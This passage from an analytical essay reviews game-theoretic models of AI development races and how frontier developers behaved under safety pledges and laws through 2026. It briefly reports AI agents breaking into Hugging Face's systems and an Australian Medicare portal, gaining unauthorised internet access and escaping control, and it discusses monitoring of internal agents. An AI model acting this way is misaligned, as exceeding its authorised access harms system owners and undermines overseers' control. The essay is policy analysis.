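If nobody yet knows anyone's ability, including their own, a developer that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the risk that the developer causes a disaster if it wins. With n developers, each has a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and developers choose complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. When μ and e both equal 1, two developers choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five choose one fifth, which gives an 80% chance.

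The model has no regulator, but its payoffs show that one could make developers better off. With two developers, each has an even chance of winning and the winner's AI works half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If a law made both choose complete safety, each developer's expected payoff would rise to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both developers know each other's abilities, because a developer that is only slightly ahead has to cut safety to stay ahead. This seems to count against letting outsiders report on what laboratories can do, although each developer in the model chooses its safety level only once, so neither can respond to what its rival does.

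Besides a safety floor, a windfall clause can work as a commitment device in this race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to donate part of an enormous profit to good causes, binding only if every rival signs. Suppose there are two developers, μ and e are again 1, and each developer values a donated dollar half as much as a dollar of its own. If they pledge two thirds of the prize, winning is worth 2/3 and losing 1/3. The gap is then small enough that both choose complete safety, and each expects 0.5, as it would under the law. Enforcement is the weak point because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company with AI this powerful might be able to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

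### When a sanction suppresses useful work

Companies in a race can also be too careful. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled companies that need many steps to reach a large prize. A careless company moves s times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. The companies copy whatever strategy seems to work for others rather than calculating the best one.

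If every company is careless, they reach the prize s times sooner but lose it with probability p. They would all be better off being careful when s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/s.

Companies that imitate each other need a higher risk than that before they become careful. In a population split evenly between careful and careless companies, a careless company wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, or three quarters on average. A careful company wins half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, or one quarter on average. A careless company's average winnings are therefore three times as large before accounting for speed and setbacks, and carelessness spreads unless p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

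With a speed advantage of 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, companies are careful without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they are careless even though they would all do better if they were all careful, so a sanction helps. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to them, and a sanction suppresses useful innovation.

A regulator who cannot tell which case applies will sometimes punish the wrong companies. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) reviewed a possible remedy, which is to sanction companies for unsafe work only if they have voluntarily committed to safety. In the model, this greatly reduced carelessness in the middle range without over-regulating the low-risk range. California's SB 53 similarly penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it requires large developers to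 write one.

Han and colleagues measure welfare by the companies' average gains, so "useful" here means useful to the competitors. With a setback risk of 20%, careless development is worth 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much to them as careful development. If every setback also did bystanders harm equal to twice the value of a careful race, careless development would be worse overall. The low-risk range in which sanctions do harm is therefore smaller for AI that can harm bystanders than for AI that can harm only its developer.

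The right rule also depends on the length of the race, and one that suits a two-year race could be a mistake in a twenty-year race. If the prize is very far off, the profit from each step outweighs it, and most companies are careful on their own. Han and colleagues found that in such cases more risk-taking would sometimes raise welfare.

### Regulating the developer, its business customers or both

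Many specialist companies adapt a developer's model for hospitals, law firms or banks, and a law can place safety duties on the developer or the specialist. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied one developer and one specialist. The developer invests in the model's performance and safety, the specialist adds to both, and the two share the revenue.

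In the main example, each unit of safety raises revenue by 1, which the companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Each company stops at 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product then has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.375, including profit from performance. Both would earn more if each added 0.5 units, but each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the return.

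Suppose a law requires the finished product, which already exceeds 0.45, to reach at least that level, and holds only the specialist responsible. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.45 regardless, so it stops investing in safety. The product's safety falls to 0.45, the developer's payoff rises to about 0.41 and the specialist's falls to 0.21. Laufer and colleagues proved that, for costs of this general shape, some weak rule on the specialist alone has this effect whenever both companies would otherwise invest in safety and performance. In their simulations, letting the companies renegotiate how they share revenue did not prevent it.

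Well-placed rules can make both companies better off. If the developer must supply a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns about 0.44.

The two companies could not reach this outcome by agreement alone. If the developer supplied 0.5 first and trusted the specialist to add the other 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.5 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.44 by adding the full amount. That would leave the developer with 0.31, less than the 0.375 it earns with no agreement, so it would not go first. Regulation works here as a commitment device, and both companies would be willing to pay for it.

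The example assumes that buyers pay as much for safety as for performance. If they paid nothing for safety, the same two floors would only add costs. The example also has a single developer, so the companies gain because the law stops them from relying on each other's work, not because it ends a race. Tsoy's market model had a similar problem in the other direction, where business customers did less when a law made the developer do more. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, rules on the developer alone never backfired, and the frontier laws in Europe and the American states put their duties on developers. The warning from Laufer and colleagues applies more to laws that regulate only particular uses of AI.

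### When companies slow down unaided

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government. In their model, two companies can watch and respond to each other, as in the repeated version of the game above. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both companies' profits.

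A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. If both advance at full speed, each company's profit grows at α − β. Both discount future profit at a rate r.

Two companies that start level with each other and with safety knowledge could pace jointly or race jointly. Under joint pacing, both advance at speed g, so there is no risk and profits grow at g(α − β). With discount rate r, a profit stream that starts at 1 is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Under joint racing, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh express that danger as a single number, the effective hazard λ, which in effect adds to the discount rate. Racing is therefore worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

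Pacing pays at least as much when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

Cancelling r and rearranging gives λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), which means the danger must be at least as large as the growth in profit that the companies give up by slowing down.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, so the threshold is 0.5. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345. Both companies would be about 16% better off pacing than racing.

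The companies might race anyway. They settle into an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither gains by changing its own strategy alone. Pacing can be an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least 0.5, because a company can always secure the racing payoff by racing. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example, so at a hazard of 0.9 both pacing and racing are possible equilibria. At that hazard, a company with a small lead over a rival that always races would get a payoff of 0.340 by slowing until the rival caught up, and 0.345 by continuing to race.

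| Effective hazard in the example | Better for both companies | What they can settle into | What a binding speed limit would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Racing | Cost both companies profit, though the public might gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Pacing | Racing or pacing | Help both companies if they would otherwise race |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Pacing | Change little |

In the middle range, a law would need to do less than in the one-off game. Once both companies are pacing and each expects the other to continue, neither wants to stop, so the law mainly has to get them to start together. A credible voluntary agreement might do the same, which is a reason to let developers discuss a slowdown. Below 0.5, no such agreement would last. The public could still want a speed limit there, because the companies in this model lose only their profits in a disaster.

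Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can race in secret. Suppose a company races in secret while its rival keeps pacing, and the rival starts to race as soon as it finds out. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, racing in secret is worth 0.345 if the rival finds out at once and 0.417 if it never does. Pacing is worth 0.40, so the company will keep pacing only if its rival would find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from revealing internal progress before launch, for instance to embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has proposed. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the developers in their model could not retaliate.

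Faster safety research also makes pacing more likely. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the upper threshold would fall from 1 to 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. A government that can't pass a speed limit could try to get the same result by funding safety research.

The pacing strategy is harder on the leader than on the laggard, because the leader waits while the laggard keeps going at full speed until it catches up. If the leader is far ahead of safety knowledge, it would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever. A leader may therefore be less keen on this strategy than on a slowdown that freezes everyone's position, which is what Karpf worried Amodei's plan would do.

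### How much a speed limit might change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race between three developers. The race begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The developers share the risk of a catastrophe, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize.

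| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | About 20 for the rivals | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, with no speed limit | 75% | About 16 | 54% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
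| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the research share that gives the three developers the highest joint payoff. They finish in 69 months instead of 18 because the group, unlike a single developer, loses only the discount on later profits when it delays, which is 0.25% a month. It therefore accepts another month whenever that lowers the total hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by at least 0.25 percentage points.

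For the group, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 points of hazard. A racing developer counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which triples that threshold to 0.75 points. Slowing down would also set it back in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The developer therefore slows down only if a month's delay removes about 8.3 points of hazard, 33 times as much as the group requires.

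Much of this is assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The racing is therefore an input, so it isn't evidence that developers race. Other assumptions include the discount rate, the size of the prize and computing power that doubles every six months.

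The model's result depends most on the chance of catastrophe when developers race at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. If it is below roughly 12%, even the strongest competition would not make developers race as hard as the model assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, but those figures also cover futures in which this kind of race never happens.

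The payoffs leave out customers, patients who would wait four more years for a medicine that such an AI might discover, and people who would die in a catastrophe. The common rule is therefore best for the developers but not necessarily for society. It is close to a halt in research, which few governments would impose. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to current proposals, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe under the more pessimistic assumptions.

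Gan applied the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed. If the audits led every developer to spend five times as much on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the developers would also put more computing power into capability research, because safer development makes speed less dangerous. The same safety spending combined with a common speed rule would cut the risk to 4%.

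Zuckerberg claims that companies can slow down individually. In this race, a developer that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. Most of the danger remains because its rivals slow down only a little.

In the model, full openness works as well as the common rule. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up everyone's AI, so each would bear the whole danger it added. The developers would then slow to the common rule's pace without a speed limit. Gan notes that in practice developers publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish reaches foreign rivals. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out attackers who could use the published findings.

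Developers in this model choose one research share for the whole race, so they cannot punish a rival that speeds up, and a voluntary pledge is bound to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can retaliate, and they can sometimes sustain pacing on their own. Whether real developers need a law therefore depends a good deal on how quickly they can see and respond to each other's moves.

### How people play the race

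In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people recruited online. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round whatever the other player did.

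The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. People in the 10% group, added later, appear to have taken somewhat more risks, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one of the paper's captions gives the opposite direction.

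The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it 57% of the time when one step behind.

This is weak evidence. The p-value is just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the analysis tested several combinations of variables. The effect did not appear in the simpler versions of the analysis. It also seemed to reverse after players had made an unsafe choice themselves, when those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose unsafe development again.

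The rival's last move was a better predictor. When the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same were about 83% higher (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would turn an even chance into 65%. The finding was also exploratory, but it held in every version of the main analysis that included the rival's last move. It fits the idea that companies match each other's carelessness and suggests that stopping one careless company could make others more careful.

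The experiment had no regulator or fines, so it tested how players behave in a race without a shared safety floor. Setbacks hurt only the player who caused them. People playing for about ten rounds may also behave differently from a company with lawyers, a board and billions of dollars at stake.

AI models are not yet a good substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game and found that their strategies differed widely. Some models could state the rules but lost track of the score, and relabelling the answers could change how a model played.

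### What researchers would have to measure

The models disagree mainly because they assume different facts about the industry, and researchers could measure some of those facts.

One open question is how much an early launch takes from rivals. In Gan's race, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against each rival by 2.5. Sales records could show whether customers who switch to a new AI model stay for years or leave when the next one appears, and how many of its customers were not paying for AI before. If most new customers soon leave, an early launch is worth less and developers have less reason to skip tests.

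Whether a voluntary agreement could work also depends on how long a company can keep a lead secret. Evaluators inside the companies could measure this by recording when each capability first appears in an internal model and when rivals learn of it. If the gap is a few weeks, developers can respond to each other and a voluntary agreement has some chance. If it is a year, a company could build a lasting lead before anyone noticed, which strengthens the case for inspections backed by law.

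Researchers also need to know what challengers would earn under a floor, because lowering that figure from 6 to 2 in the two-company game turned a rule that helps everyone into one that hurts the laggard. They could use a challenger's accounts to estimate how much of its revenue comes from launching before the leaders, and how much from lower prices or special features that extra testing would not affect. There are few such companies, so any estimate would be rough.

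In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a safety floor on both companies raises their profits only because buyers pay for the added safety. How much buyers will pay for safety is therefore the key fact for rules on specialists. Developers could measure it by offering business customers the same AI model with and without an additional independent check and comparing the prices they accept.

A better experiment would add a regulator to the race game. Researchers could fine some pairs for unsafe choices, vary the chance of detection and start one player several steps behind. They could preregister the prediction that lagging players take more risks. This design would directly test whether a safety floor benefits both players or only the leader.

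The effective hazard is the hardest to measure, because measuring it directly would require a series of catastrophes. Incident reports will give some indication of how often models escape control on a small scale. Developers could also publish how many serious faults they found in the last weeks of testing, which would show what they would have missed by launching earlier. Neither figure would measure how likely a small failure is to become a large one, so developers will still rely partly on judgement, and they may disagree. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that put the hazard at 0.4 would think racing was better for both companies, while a rival that put it at 0.8 would want both to slow down.

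## How developers have behaved under promises and under law

Frontier developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and the first binding rules for their models took effect in August 2025. Their conduct since then is evidence of whether competition pushes them towards less safety or more. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, so it shows what they promised more reliably than what they did.

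### Competing for staff

According to Amodei, good safety practices spread through hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of a responsible practice it had adopted. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He sees a similar effect on customers and the media. He also acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because the leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

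Competition for researchers could plausibly lead developers to adopt safety practices. If a practice costs a developer $10 million a year and attracts three researchers, each worth $5 million a year more to the company than the people it would otherwise hire, it pays for itself even if no customer notices it. Researchers may also care about strangers whom customers have no reason to protect, so hiring could lead developers to address some dangers that the market for AI products leaves out. But hiring can spread only the practices that candidates know about.

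Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. The best-documented case is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) review of the policy's effects. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, 17 months after Anthropic. The governments' deadline explains Meta's timing better than pressure from recruits does.

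### How well developers kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

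The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But Wang and colleagues counted missing documents as failures, and companies have good reason not to publish their defences. Some of the 11 train few models of their own, and Meta had been giving its weights away. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of poor security. The study also could not show how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour, since some might have tested their models and paid outsiders to find flaws anyway.

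*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 safety frameworks that developers promised in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than a company's actual practice.

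A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. If competition reliably spread good practices, more developers should have been close to that score. Some of the best commitments also came from companies outside the frontier. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, made the strongest commitment to outside audits. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so developers had no example to copy on that point.

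The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most recent broad ratings. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The table compares their overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous winter.

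| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 |

In a race to the top, the lowest-scoring companies should catch up. Meta caught up slightly, but the average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which have little to do with how safely a company builds its models.

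### Promises that depend on rivals

The panel's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached specified danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported this. Several frameworks now make a company's safeguards depend partly on what other developers do.

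| Framework | Situation | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before 2026 | A rival lacks equivalent safeguards | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "We may adjust our requirements" |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its model adds little risk beyond rivals' models | Use this to justify a release |
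| Meta, as scored in 2025 | Another model already makes the same attack possible | Treat its own model as below the danger threshold |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A close rival has weak safeguards | Continue, although it would "strongly consider" a pause |

If three developers have such clauses and one drops an expensive safeguard, the second may do the same, and the third can cite both as precedent. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry in this way. The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed standards could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker ones. Both are right, and the conflict between these two concerns is the main reason for wanting a shared minimum standard.

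Under its clause, OpenAI would lower a requirement only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment and judging that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause still drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. One weakness is that OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met those conditions.

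Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it set safeguards for each level of capability and committed to pausing development if it could not meet them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

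An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company will still delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it loses the lead in the meantime. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It makes no such promise if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when competition puts the most pressure on a careful company.

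The appendix could still support cooperation if every frontier developer adopted the same terms and could see that the others were keeping them, because each would then have to match the rest. But Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about its competitors before it is bound, and rivals seldom share that much with each other. Inspectors with access to every company could provide the evidence, whether or not the law required the inspections.

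These clauses show that developers expect competition to limit their caution, but not that it has already made them cut safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead. It made the change partly because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and because RAND, a research organisation, had found the strongest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic explained its reasoning at length, whereas xAI gave no clear justification when, in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

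Smaller revisions have weakened some of Anthropic's commitments and strengthened others. Anthropic (2026) logs these changes by date. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Each of these changes may be sensible, but a company that can revise its promises can loosen one that it would otherwise break.

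### What restraint has cost

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, not to the public, so that they could secure their software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. In June, Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

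Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers had waited about two months. The wait cost Anthropic the sales it would have made to them, minus what it gained from the selected organisations and from the publicity. If its rivals were on Epoch AI's trend line, the wait used up less than a third of Anthropic's lead in this skill. By August, OpenAI was also releasing some models to selected partners first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic or responded to the same danger.

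OpenAI sacrificed more when it held back in August. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and a new model, Astra, did unusually well in hacking tests on 7 August. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also put its largest planned training run on hold.

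OpenAI expanded the automated system that monitors its models for misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that staff who cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes must stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's use of its models, for example, the total computing cost of running them would rise by about 5%. The Next Web reported that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its work the system covered.

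Anthropic did not follow, pointing to a 186-page risk report and saying that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. METR, which evaluates AI models, later reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still too limited. It did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a higher risk. Anthropic's decision may have been right, but the evidence for it was weaker than the company suggested.

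OpenAI kept its place in the market despite the pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, when OpenAI had so many customers that it stopped accepting new ones for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power. At a staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though he had no agreement from them.

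OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to prevent this from leading to unauthorised actions. Other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown by then, but Beaumont reported no comparable pause by any of them. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index.

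These cases support Zuckerberg's claim that a developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But each pause lasted only weeks, and no company lost its place among the leading developers. A six-month delay would be a much harder test of his claim. The pauses also did little to slow other developers, as Gan's model would predict.

### An attempt to agree on limits

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric, which measures how well a model predicts text.

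To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each word that came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each one in four has a perplexity of 4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

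Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could adjust its model so that a word with a probability of 90% gets only 50%. The perplexity on those words would rise from 1.1 to 2, although the model would still rank the same word first and could give the same answers. An inspector would have to examine the unadjusted model to detect the change.

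Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This objection to OpenAI's plan is serious because OpenAI considers large reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work and had stopped some of them in August.

A better measure might combine several secret tests of what models can do. But the companies would still need to agree on the tests, allow outsiders to run them and accept some penalty for exceeding the limit. Kaplan's quick, detailed reply suggests that rivals can discuss such a measure without a law, but it does not show that either company would stop at a limit while the other went past it.

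### Conduct since the laws took effect

The clearest change since the new laws took effect is in what companies publish. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

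OpenAI (2026) announced in May that its Frontier Governance Framework, written specifically for the new rules, would explain how the company's practices fit California's law and the European code. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The new framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, although the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*).

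Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in a separate compliance framework. SB 53 gives a company good reason to put modest commitments in the document that a court can enforce and ambitious ones in a policy that the company can change. The law may also discourage firm promises. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that the law played a part.

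The effect on incident reporting is harder to see because developers send their SB 53 reports to California's emergency services office in confidence, and the office will publish its first anonymised summary only in 2027. Companies disclose some incidents voluntarily, often late. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the incident may not have been serious enough to trigger California's reporting duty.

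Outside access can reveal what a company's own account leaves out. OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had focused especially on the work it considered riskiest, including large reinforcement learning runs. But METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when its three-week test began. The two accounts may refer to different dates or systems. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It gave METR's tester access voluntarily, so the law was not directly responsible for the discovery.

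Neither California's attorney general nor the European Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under the new rules by early December 2026. The Commission had held that power for only four months. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also unclear in California what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The lack of fines could mean that developers are complying or that officials cannot yet identify violations.

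The US government has used older laws more forcefully. In June, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. These restrictions changed what the companies could sell much more directly than SB 53 did. They also show why developers want clear rules, since no published safety standard set out in advance what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the department.

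### Separating the law from other causes

The law is probably the main reason for the new compliance documents, because developers wrote them to meet it. Accidents and alarming test results better explain OpenAI's pauses, which no AI safety law required. Customers may have influenced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of the accidents that cause it, especially for companies preparing to go public.

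There are too few companies to compare those the law covers with those it does not, and the existing safety scores are hard to interpret. xAI's score almost halved in the months after California's law took effect, even though xAI is one of only two companies with models above the law's threshold in Epoch AI's count. Mistral, in Europe, received the lowest score, but a public rating may miss some of its work because the European code has developers give their frameworks to the AI Office. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. California's law therefore does not explain why Anthropic assesses those models carefully, though the European duties, which become stricter at 10^25, might.

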